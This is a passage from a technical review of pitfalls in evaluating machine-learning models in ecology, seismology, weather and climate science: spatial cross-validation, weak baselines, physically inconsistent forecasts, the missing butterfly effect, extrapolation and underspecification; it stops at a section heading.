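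A researcher who ranked the 36 variables by importance and concluded that the top ones control forest biomass would be at serious risk of a false discovery. The same doubt applies to a global map of soil nematodes that used 73 predictors and reported an $R^2$ of 0.86. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 with coordinates alone. They claim only that the published biomass maps would be no better than direct interpolation between the measured sites, not that the maps are wrong. Their negative result applies only to the satellite measures they used, which left out seasonal changes in the forest's reflectance.

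### The dispute over block cross-validation

Block cross-validation holds out whole regions. The modeller divides the map into squares or clusters, ideally larger than the range of autocorrelation, and tests a model on each block after training it on the others. By 2020 many ecologists regarded this as the proper remedy.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that it answers the wrong question. The accuracy of a map is a property of all its $N$ cells:

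$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat z(s_i)-z(s_i)\big)^2},$$

where $\hat z$ is the mapped value and $z$ the true one. Some cells lie close to training plots and the map is good there. Leaving them out of the test makes the map look worse than it is. The sound procedure is to draw new test sites at random from the whole map, with known probabilities. Some will fall next to training plots, but no more often than they should, and the estimate is unbiased however strong the autocorrelation. What makes these sites independent, in the sense that matters for estimating the average, is the random draw and not their distance from the training data.

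They tested this on part of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the actual error. They drew 500 training sites, built a random forest, estimated its error in several ways, compared the estimates with the actual error over the whole map, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training sites were spread over the whole region, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in every case, and the worst was the one that removed all training data within 350 km of the test point. Error estimates from fresh random samples were correct on average. The map was one of two that Ploton and colleagues had criticised, but this hardly matters, because comparing error estimates requires only a surface with realistic spatial structure.

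The two results are compatible. For example, if 80% of a map's cells lie near training plots and have a mean squared error of 1, and the other 20% are remote and have a mean squared error of 4, the map's true mean squared error is 1.6. If the plots are tightly clustered, ordinary cross-validation gives about 1, the error for the nearby cells, because every held-out plot has close neighbours. Block cross-validation gives about 4, the error for the remote cells.

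Which method to use therefore depends on the question. A new random sample is the best way to estimate the average error of a finished map, and ordinary cross-validation is an acceptable substitute if the training sites are spread evenly. Block cross-validation estimates how well the model would do in a region without data. It is also better for learning what drives the biomass, since a model that only reproduces values from nearby sites will do badly on it. The central African study's result for latitude and longitude is direct evidence that the ecological variables added little, so Wadoux and colleagues seem too harsh in denying that the study examined the relation between biomass and the predictors at all.

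Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, note that several later studies cited Wadoux and colleagues to justify random splits, even though that team's Amazon experiment had found that random splits gave overly optimistic results for clustered data. They recommend measuring the distance from each map cell to its nearest training site, then choosing folds so that held-out sites are about as far from their nearest training sites as the map cells are. This gives close to a random split when sites are evenly spread and block-like folds when they are clustered.

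In a rerun of the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, this method gave reliable estimates in three. In the fourth, the model had to predict for an entirely separate region, and every form of cross-validation, including the block version, overestimated the model's accuracy. Linnenbrink helped develop the method, so a test by others would carry more weight. The paper also warns that researchers create leakage when they use the same cross-validation to choose a model and to report its final accuracy, however they draw the folds.

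### The area of applicability

A single accuracy figure for a whole map doesn't show where the model lacked training data. The nematode map, for instance, covers central Africa and north-east Asia, but none of its training data came from those regions. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposes marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

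Their method rescales each predictor to a common spread and multiplies it by a weight $w_j$, the importance of that predictor in the trained model. For a new place $k$, it then finds the most similar training site:

$$d_k=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj}-x_{ij})^2}.$$

Distance here measures differences in conditions such as rainfall and temperature, not distance on the ground. The dissimilarity index $d_k/\bar d$ divides the distance from a new place to its nearest training site, $d_k$, by the average distance between pairs of training sites, $\bar d$. In one of their examples, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07, and the new place differs more from its closest match than two training sites differ from each other on average.

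Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off by calculating the same index for every training site, measuring only to sites in other folds, and taking the value that 95% of the sites fall below. Places above the cut-off are outside the area. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the area agreed closely with the cross-validation error, and the error outside was considerably higher. They chose the 95% level because it gave the best agreement in those same simulations, so the close agreement is partly a result of that choice. The rerun of the Amazon experiment gives some further support, because its estimates moved closer to the true error once Linnenbrink and colleagues left out places outside the area.

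The method is useful because a popular measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among the trees of a random forest, may not grow as conditions move away from the training data. But one similar training site is enough to bring a place inside the area, so the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training sites lie within the cut-off. More fundamentally, the index depends entirely on the recorded predictors and the weights the model gives them. Two forests with the same climate and different logging histories look identical if nobody recorded the logging, and if a model relies on a spurious predictor, the index will measure similarity mostly by that predictor.

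### Weak rivals

Latitude and longitude were a good baseline for the biomass model because any ecological explanation had to outperform them. Without such a baseline, even a properly run test on new cases can be misleading.

*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to predict where aftershocks would occur. The researchers divided the rock around each large earthquake into cells 5 km on a side and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. The network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, used 12 stress values to estimate the probability that a cell would have at least one aftershock within a year. On earthquakes left out of training, its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb failure stress change, a widely used measure of whether an earthquake pushes nearby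 faults towards slipping.

The trouble was the comparison. The paper's own figures give an AUC of about 0.847 for each of two simple stress measures, used alone. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that several of the same researchers had already reported scores of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017. They fed one of them, the sum of the absolute stress components, into a logistic regression with two parameters and matched the network's 0.85. They then dropped stress altogether and used the distance $r$ from the fault rupture and the average slip $d$ of the main earthquake, both in metres:

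$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18\,-\,2.32\log_{10}r\,+\,1.16\log_{10}d)}}.$$

This version, with three coefficients, scored 0.86 and is easy to interpret. Rearranging it shows that the odds of an aftershock, $p/(1-p)$, are very nearly proportional to $\sqrt{d}/r$, so at ten times the distance the odds are about a tenth as large.

DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade answered a separate critique by the data scientist Rajiv Shah in a letter. They said that their goal had been "to gain some insight into aftershock location patterns" and that they had achieved it (Synced, 2019). The network did find a simple pattern without assuming how the surrounding faults were oriented. But the paper also suggested that the stress measures resembling the network's output may control how earthquakes trigger one another. The test cannot support that, since a formula that doesn't include stress did at least as well.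 In addition, only about one in 20 of the cells that the network or the regressions flagged had an aftershock.

Earthquake forecasting still has this problem. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network predicted weekly earthquake counts on a map grid better than a linear model did. The network no longer did better once the linear model had a separate constant for each grid cell, which let it learn how often earthquakes usually happen there.

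A larger body of evidence comes from attempts to speed up the solution of partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change across space and time. Standard programs solve them accurately but slowly, and a trained network may be faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison. The network and the standard solver must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the problem. Papers often break the first condition by comparing a fast but less accurate network with the high-accuracy program that produced its training data. That program would also run much faster on a coarser grid, so this kind of comparison can show a large speedup even between two runs of the same program.

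McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a standard method. Sixty (79%) broke at least one condition, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. When unsure, McGreivy and Hakim usually gave a paper the benefit of the doubt. They repeated the comparisons in ten papers with better standard solvers, and the solvers beat the network in seven. One reported speed-up of 1,000 times shrank to seven times, and another turned into a tenfold slowdown. The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

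Researchers also tend not to report unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers using physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises violations of the equations and which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only 8% mentioned relative speed or computational demands in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver. Weak comparisons are therefore not limited to black boxes. The false claim in these cases is about the method, not nature, since a network that is slower than a standard solver may still solve its equation correctly. The search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate, where the record of learned models may be quite different.

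McGreivy and Hakim want scientists to set shared challenge problems with agreed measures of success, as biologists did for protein folding. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that an outside party keep the test data secret. Both ideas would make it harder to tune a model to the test data or compare it only with a weak baseline, but they would not fix a badly drawn sample. If the organisers of a forest-mapping contest took their secret test plots from the same logging concessions as the training plots, a model could still win by copying values from nearby training plots.

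## Predictions that break physical laws

A test on independent data can still miss a physically impossible prediction, because most test scores evaluate each output separately. For example, the mean squared error of a lake model does not measure how the predicted temperature at one depth relates to the predicted temperature just below it. Physical laws mostly describe such relations, so a model can break them while making only small errors.

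### Heavy water on top of light water

Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C. Above that it gets lighter as it warms, so in summer a lake's warm water floats on its cold water. A standard formula gives the density $\rho$, in kilograms per cubic metre, at a temperature of $T$ °C:

$$\rho = 1000\left(1-\frac{(T+288.9414)(T-3.9863)^2}{508929.2\,(T+68.12963)}\right).$$

Because denser water sinks, density should not decrease with depth $d$:

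$$\rho(d_1)\le\rho(d_2)\quad\text{if } d_1<d_2.$$

Suppose the water is 20.2 °C at 3 m and 20.1 °C at 4 m. One model predicts 20.4 and 20.3 °C, and another predicts 20.0 and 20.3 °C. Both are wrong by 0.2 °C at each depth, so they have the same squared error. The first profile is possible, but in the second, the formula gives a density of 998.23 kg per cubic metre at 3 m and 998.17 at 4 m, so the heavier water is on top. It would sink and mix with the water below.

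Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, found that this happens a lot. They trained a small network on 3,000 temperature measurements from Mille Lacs, a large lake in Minnesota. Its test error was 1.18 °C, against 1.69 °C for the General Lake Model calibrated on the same measurements. They then checked the density rule on a grid of days and depths, which requires no measurements because it only compares predictions with each other. The network broke the rule on about 73% of days and the process-based model almost never did. Giving the network the process-based model's output as an extra input made it more accurate, but it still broke the rule about 72% of the time. (A training penalty for inverted densities did much better, as a later section describes.)

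The 73% includes inversions of any size, and real lakes also break the rule briefly, for instance when the surface cools at night. Karpatne and colleagues call the network "unfit for use in the process of scientific discovery". That judgment is fair for studying how often the lake mixes, which depends on small density differences, but it seems too strong for predicting whether the surface is warm enough for a certain fish.

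Ocean forecasts have the same problem. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) measures the share of water in three forecasts that is strongly unstable, using a quantity $N^2$ that is negative where heavier water lies on top. Water counts as strongly unstable when $N^2$ is below $-10^{-5}$ per second squared, and the lake profile above would have a value of about $-6\times10^{-4}$. The ordinary error measures could not show whether this share was growing or shrinking. One system, Skyocean, had fairly small errors in sea level, but its currents did not match the slopes of its own sea surface.

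### Why the best-scoring forecast is too smooth

Minimising squared error also causes a more systematic distortion when the future is uncertain. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns tomorrow, with equal probability, and lower the air pressure there by 40 hectopascals (hPa). A forecaster who picks the right town makes no error, but one who picks the wrong town is off by 40 hPa in both places, having missed the real storm and predicted one that never came. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors for the wrong pick add up to $40^2+40^2=3200$, so picking a town gives an average total of 1,600. Forecasting a drop of 20 hPa in both towns always gives a total of $20^2+20^2=800$. This forecast has half the expected loss, but it is certain to be wrong, because it shows two weak storms and there will be one strong one.

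The same holds for any uncertain quantity $Y$ and forecast $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-a\big)^2.$$

The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero when $a$ is the average of the possible outcomes. Some models, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather, minimise absolute error instead, which makes the median the best forecast. That can be even worse for storms. If a storm will hit one of three towns and each is equally likely, any given town will probably have no storm, so the median forecast is no storm anywhere.

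*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) says that this smoothing is not necessarily a defect, because it helps models predict large weather systems well and remain stable when they run on their own output. It also suppresses extremes and fine detail.

Averaging breaks only some physical laws. If warm water lies on top in every possible state of a summer lake, it also lies on top in their average, so the inversions in Mille Lacs must have another cause, probably that the network fitted each depth imperfectly. But kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average forecast has no wind and therefore no kinetic energy, even though both possible winds have the same positive kinetic energy.

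An ensemble forecast avoids the averaging by presenting many separate possible futures, but developers often train ensembles with a score applied to each variable or place on its own. Beucler and colleagues point out that even when each of these distributions is right, their combinations may be unrealistic. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that the ensemble model FourCastNet 3 gains energy, whereas most models trained on squared error lose it.

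### Wind, pressure and temperature in weather models

Two approximate laws are useful for checking weather forecasts. In hydrostatic balance, the upward push of air pressure supports the weight of the air, so the thickness of a layer between two pressure levels depends on its temperature. Warming the layer between 850 and 500 hPa by 1 °C makes it about 16 m thicker. In geostrophic balance, the force from pressure differences cancels the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation, and the wind blows along lines of equal height on a pressure surface. Its speed is

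$$V_g=\frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x},$$

where $g$ is gravity, $\Delta z/\Delta x$ is the slope of the surface and $f$ measures the effect of rotation at that latitude. At 45° a slope of 100 m in 1,000 km gives a wind of about 9.5 metres per second.

Real winds depart from geostrophic balance, especially in storms, where air converges and rises. Forecast winds should depart from it about as much as real winds do, so a smaller departure isn't always better.

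*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), an early detailed check of Pangu-Weather's forecasts, found that they lacked energy at scales below about 500–700 km, although the model's grid points are less than 30 km apart. The unbalanced part of the wind was too weak, and weakened further as the forecast went on. Rising and sinking motion over the oceans, averaged over a few days in September 2023, was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the physics-based model behind ERA5. In a forecast of Typhoon Doksuri five and a half days ahead, the central pressure fell only to 986 hPa, compared with 957 hPa in the forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model and an actual value of 944 hPa.

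Bonavita concludes that the model's wind and pressure become increasingly inconsistent with each other, but more precisely, its winds were too close to geostrophic balance. Later work suggests that this is mostly a side effect of smoothing. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) finds that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather are also closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5, but most of the difference disappears after smoothing ERA5 to the same level of detail. These models seem to have learned the relation between wind and pressure at the scales they represent.

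Averaging over possible futures cannot fully explain the smoothing, though. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with the average of ECMWF's ensemble. After one day, the ensemble average had lost almost no detail, while Pangu-Weather had already lost a lot. By day five, Pangu-Weather had more energy than the ensemble average in large weather systems. Design choices also affect the smoothing, since some models filter out fine detail internally.

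In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) compared five models on ten-day forecasts starting on each day of 2020. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based model, and NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of air flow and learns the remaining processes. The other three are black boxes. Effective resolution here is the wavelength below which a forecast retains less than half of ERA5's wind energy. The other columns show differences from ERA5, so zero is ideal.

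| Model | Effective resolution at 12 hours (km) | Effective resolution at 10 days (km) | Excess wind imbalance at 10 days (m/s) | Water drift (% per day) | Energy drift (% per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | −0.5 | +0.02 | +0.003 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 505 | 1.8 | −0.27 | −0.018 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 1,127 | 2.1 | +0.18 | −0.002 |
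| FuXi | 334 | 3,128 | 28.8 | not available | not available |

All three black-box models clearly lose detail. FuXi's winds are also out of balance with its pressure field. Averaging cannot explain this, because the average of balanced states is also balanced. Kasteleyn and colleagues suggest that FuXi may produce artificial noise at the scale of the grid.

The conservation results are mixed, although the paper concludes that models trained only to minimise error tend to drift. GraphCast's energy drifted less than that of the physics-based HRES. NeuralGCM conserved dry air almost perfectly, but the paper used ERA5's surface pressure to calculate this, so the result is weak evidence about the model itself.

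All the learned models were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, which the paper attributes to smoothing. For GraphCast, the difference after ten days is equivalent to only about 0.13 °C. As the paper acknowledges, most of ERA5's imbalance comes from interpolation and from combining observations with a model, so a forecast without that imbalance may not have lost any real weather.

### Physical structure in extreme weather

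Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, extended these checks to 820 extreme events from 2022–2025: 314 heat events, 106 cold events, 275 episodes of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones that made landfall. They fixed 6,317 forecasting tasks without looking at any model's output, and defined 25 diagnostics. For rain, these include how much moisture the winds carry into a region. For cyclones, they include how fast air circulates around the centre and how warm the core is. The researchers calculated each diagnostic from both the forecast and ERA5 and converted the error $E$ into a score:

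$$q=100\,e^{-(E/S)^2},$$

where $S$ is a fixed scale for that diagnostic. Perfect agreement scores 100, and an error equal to $S$ scores 37.

All six AI models did better than the US Global Forecast System (GFS), the only physics-based model in the comparison. The Chinese model FengWu came first with an overall score of 46.0. Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had about 42, two versions of FourCastNet had 38 and 36, and GFS had 26.8.

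This is evidence against black-box models being generally worse at physical structure, but the comparison favoured them. They started from ERA5 and were scored against it, whereas GFS started from its own analysis of the weather. Scoring GFS against its own analyses raised its score only to 30.3, so the choice of reference does not explain the whole gap. The double penalty may explain more of it. Outside cyclones, the benchmark compares diagnostics place by place, so a forecast with sharp features in slightly wrong positions loses points that a smoother forecast keeps. Wang and colleagues also had no continuous archive of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts to include.

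The physical scores largely agreed with ordinary accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 overall and 0.70 for cyclones, but the two could differ in individual cases. For the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by no more than 10% on any of 15 ordinary error measures, yet their physical scores were 9.5 points apart. In one heatwave, Aurora's errors were about 26% larger than FourCastNet 3's, but its physical score was almost 13 points higher. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such disagreements are.

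### The missing butterfly effect

Small errors in the starting conditions grow in any chaotic system. Atmospheric scientists use "butterfly effect" here to mean something stronger, that the smaller a disturbance is, the faster it grows at first. Tiny disturbances multiply within storm clouds in hours and then spread to larger scales. Further improvements in measurement therefore bring diminishing gains, and simulations put the ultimate limit of weather prediction at about two weeks.

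Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny starting errors did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly imply that weather is predictable without limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in current forecasts, the model behaved much like physics-based simulations.

The follow-up by Selz and Craig, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six AI models with starting disturbances a thousandth of the usual size. In the physics-based reference model, ICON, run on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. The other four showed some, but it came from numerical noise and was scattered over the map rather than concentrated where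 it was raining. This growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when the researchers ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU.

All the main experiments started from the same date, but they rule out two simple explanations. A version of ICON with an 80 km grid, about as smooth as most of the AI models, still had fast growth, so smoothness alone is not the cause. NeuralGCM failed even though it solves the equations of air flow, so including some physics is not enough.

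Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them accurately but had no butterfly effect. A network that received the full data had a butterfly effect similar to the true system's, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All 12 networks, including this one, minimised squared error, so averaging over possible futures is probably not the main cause.

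Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four networks with time steps from one hour to 24 hours. Run continuously, the 24-hour network had useful skill for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0 days, but small disturbances grew much faster in the one-hour network. This comparison is less convincing because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast a day and can add errors each time. The disturbances in it also didn't necessarily grow fastest where it was raining.

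The same team trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. This is practically impossible with physical equations, because friction and mixing make small errors grow rapidly when the equations run backwards. But a network trained on ERA5 made skillful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out fast processes makes the learned system easier to predict in both directions. They caution that scientists' understanding of the butterfly effect relies heavily on numerical simulations, so disagreement with a simulation does not by itself prove an AI model wrong.

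### Responses to artificial disturbances

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) provides the best evidence that a black box can learn real dynamics. Hakim and Masanam started Pangu-Weather from an average atmosphere, smoother than any day in its training data. They subtracted the change the model predicted for that state, so that the atmosphere stayed still until they added local disturbances. They expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented it.

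That did not happen in any of the four experiments. Weak heating over the tropics produced waves that spread gradually towards both poles. A trough of low pressure near Japan developed into a chain of realistic storms. In the hardest test, the researchers lowered one pressure surface without changing the wind. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. It then turned clockwise until, after six hours, it was blowing nearly along the contours, as geostrophic balance requires. Weak low-pressure systems in the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hPa deep. A strong one died out when the researchers removed all moisture from the air.

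A model probably could not do this by matching stored weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results mostly by eye, against theory and earlier studies, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The disturbances were also large and mostly involved large-scale motion, so the results do not conflict with Pangu-Weather's weak vertical motion and lack of a butterfly effect.

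A similar test in biochemistry had the opposite result. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) mutated proteins to fill the pocket where the molecule normally sits. The models still placed the molecule there with high confidence, even where the interaction was physically impossible. This suggests the models had memorised where such molecules usually go. According to the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill wants future models to include physical and chemical laws.

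Such mutants are a severe test because they are unlike the natural proteins in the training data, but the laws of physics apply to them too. These models can still be useful for ordinary proteins. In a later test with more than 500 molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein, co-folding predicted the molecules' positions better than an established docking program did. A chemist can use those predictions, but should not use the same model to judge whether a mutation would stop a drug from binding.

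### When inconsistency matters

Many users need only one output. A grower deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost needs tomorrow's minimum temperature and doesn't care whether the forecast winds at 500 hPa are in balance. Bonavita similarly says that AI forecasts can be effective when large weather systems determine the outcome and physical consistency is not crucial to the user.

Consistency matters more when errors accumulate. If all of Pangu-Weather's energy drift appeared as cooling, the atmosphere would cool by roughly 0.04 °C a day. Over a ten-day forecast, this is less than half a degree and easy to miss among other errors, but over a year it would come to about 16 °C. The drift in HRES, a physics-based model, is more than half as large, so physics-based forecasting models also need their energy budgets checked before they are used for climate simulation. Developers can correct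 totals such as energy after each step, as a later section describes.

Physical inconsistency also matters when one model's output becomes another's input. A river model that receives rain and evaporation from an inconsistent forecast may include water that has no physical source. Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* and report that AI forecasts are harder to pass on to other disciplines because they break physical laws. Water managers, foresters and insurers already use physics-based forecasts and combine several variables in their own calculations.

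The risk of a false discovery is greatest when researchers use a model to study a process that the model doesn't reproduce. Beucler and colleagues mention recent studies in which AI models could predict weather more than two weeks ahead if researchers optimised the starting conditions. Those models may not reproduce the rapid growth of small disturbances that is thought to limit forecasts to two weeks, so their success is not good evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted further ahead.

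## How models behave outside their training data

A ten-day weather forecast starts from a state of the atmosphere that resembles many days in the training record. A projection of a warmer climate is out-of-distribution, meaning that it concerns conditions outside the range or combinations covered by the training data. Many functions can fit the same training data equally well but give very different answers beyond it. The model's design and chance events during training determine which function it learns, and the test score is the same whichever one that is.

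### What common models do past the last data point

The pressure of water vapour in saturated air rises steeply with temperature, from 31.7 hPa at 25 °C to 56.3 hPa at 35 °C and about 96 hPa at 45 °C. Several models fitted to measurements between 0 and 25 °C will give different predictions at 35 °C, even if they all fit the measurements almost perfectly.

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 24 °C, and predicts the average value of the training cases with the same answers. Temperatures of 35 °C and 45 °C give the same answers as 25 °C, so the tree makes the same prediction for all three, at most 31.7 hPa, the highest value in its training data. A random forest cannot exceed that value either, because none of its trees can.

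Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. With one input $x$ and one layer of units, the network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\;w_ix+b_i).$$

Each unit adds one bend to the curve. Past the last bend, every unit either outputs zero or grows linearly with $x$, so their sum is a straight line. If that line has the true curve's slope at 25 °C, the network predicts 50.6 hPa at 35 °C, 10% too low, and 69.5 hPa at 45 °C, 28% too low. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer networks with many inputs also quickly become linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. Such networks therefore extrapolate well when the true relation is linear.

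Other networks use units such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output levels off for large inputs. A weighted sum of such units also levels off, at a value that the training data barely constrain. But a network does not always behave like its individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that goes to zero on one side and grows on the other. The network of GELUs diverged on both sides of the data, presumably because some units grew in one direction and some in the other. The paper also cites a proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data, so high confidence does not show that an input resembles that data.

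Thermodynamics supplies the right curve for water vapour, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, but nothing in the training of these models refers to it.

### Underspecification

Models of the same type, trained on the same data, can also diverge. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a textbook epidemic model without any neural network. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

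$$I(t)\approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-1/D)\,t}.$$

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. For example, $\beta=1.1$ with $D=1$ and $\beta=0.15$ with $D=20$ both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is about 0.4% for the first pair and 30% for the second. In a city of a million people, that is the difference between roughly 4,000 and 300,000 simultaneous infections, and both forecasts fit the early data equally well.

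The equations in this example are exactly right, because D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from them. So a process-based model can be underspecified too. Independent information, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious, helps with this problem.

The team found the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur in groups whose members almost always appear together, so each model could use a different variant to represent each group. All 1,000 models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank study. Their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants, and the models' rankings on the two sets of participants were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.135).

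D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a spurious predictor really does improve the score. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any well-trained model would learn to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the error, whereas an underspecified procedure can produce a different error each time. ACE's reliance on carbon dioxide is at least partly due to underspecification, since many ways of dividing the warming between carbon dioxide and the ocean fit the historical record.

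A simple check is to train the model several times with different random starting weights and compare the results under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, and found signs of underspecification in all of them. Disagreement between the copies is a clear warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because they can all make the same error. A thousand random forests would all predict a vapour pressure of no more than 31.7 hPa for saturated air at 45 °C, which is far too low.

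### The first learned convection schemes

Climate modellers encountered the problem early. A climate model typically divides the atmosphere into cells 50–100 km wide, which are much larger than storm clouds. Modellers therefore add approximate formulas, called parameterizations, for the combined effect of clouds and other small-scale processes in each cell. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) proposed replacing these formulas with a deep neural network, trained on data from a model that needs more computing power because it explicitly simulates convection, the rising of warm, moist air.

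In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) used a random forest to represent convection in an idealised climate model, then warmed the climate. A forest trained only on the original climate reproduced that climate accurately, including its heaviest rain, but did not capture the change to the warmer one. A forest trained on both climates captured the change and, more surprisingly, so did one trained only on the warm climate.

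They explain that a forest trained on the warm climate can learn about the original climate's tropics from the warm climate's middle latitudes, which resemble them, but the original climate has no region that resembles the warm climate's tropics. Suppose temperatures run from 0 to 27 °C in the original climate and from 6 to 33 °C in the warm one. A forest trained on the original climate has no examples above 27 °C, where convection is strongest, and its output there cannot exceed the values it learned at lower temperatures. A forest trained on the warm climate lacks only examples from 0 to 6 °C, where there is probably little convection.

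### The uniform ocean-warming experiment

Climate scientists have a standard test of how a whole model atmosphere responds to warming. They raise the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere, usually 2 or 4 °C, leave carbon dioxide unchanged, and compare the resulting climate with that of an unaltered run. The atmosphere adjusts quickly, so ten simulated years can be enough.

Warming of 4 °C is well outside the historical record. Chen, Leung and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) that sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year. El Niño can warm a large patch of the Pacific by that much, but the rest of the ocean doesn't warm along with it.

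The best-understood result is that land warms more than the ocean, even when the experimenter warms only the ocean. Rising air cools, but moist air cools more slowly than dry air because its vapour condenses and releases heat. A warmer ocean puts more vapour into the air, so the air high above it warms more than the surface. The tropical atmosphere cannot sustain large horizontal temperature differences at those heights, so the air high above the land warms by about as much. Near the ground, air over land is drier and must rise further before its vapour condenses, so the temperature difference between the ground and the upper air changes less than it does over the sea. If the ocean surface warms by 2 °C and the air far above by 3 °C, perfectly dry land would also have to warm by about 3 °C. Real land contains some moisture, so it warms by between 2 and 3 °C.

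Nobody has observed a world with a uniformly warmer ocean, so a model's prediction for one can't be checked against observations. But the argument about land does not depend on the details of any one model, and physics-based models agree closely on how much the air would warm. Chen and colleagues found that in seven of these models, air near the surface warmed by an average of 1.05 °C for each degree of ocean warming, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 °C. The average is above 1 largely because of the extra warming over land. In ERA5, recent warming is also strongest over land and the Arctic, although rising carbon dioxide contributed to that directly. Physicists are much less sure about some other results, such as how clouds will change the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects.

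### AIMIP Phase 1

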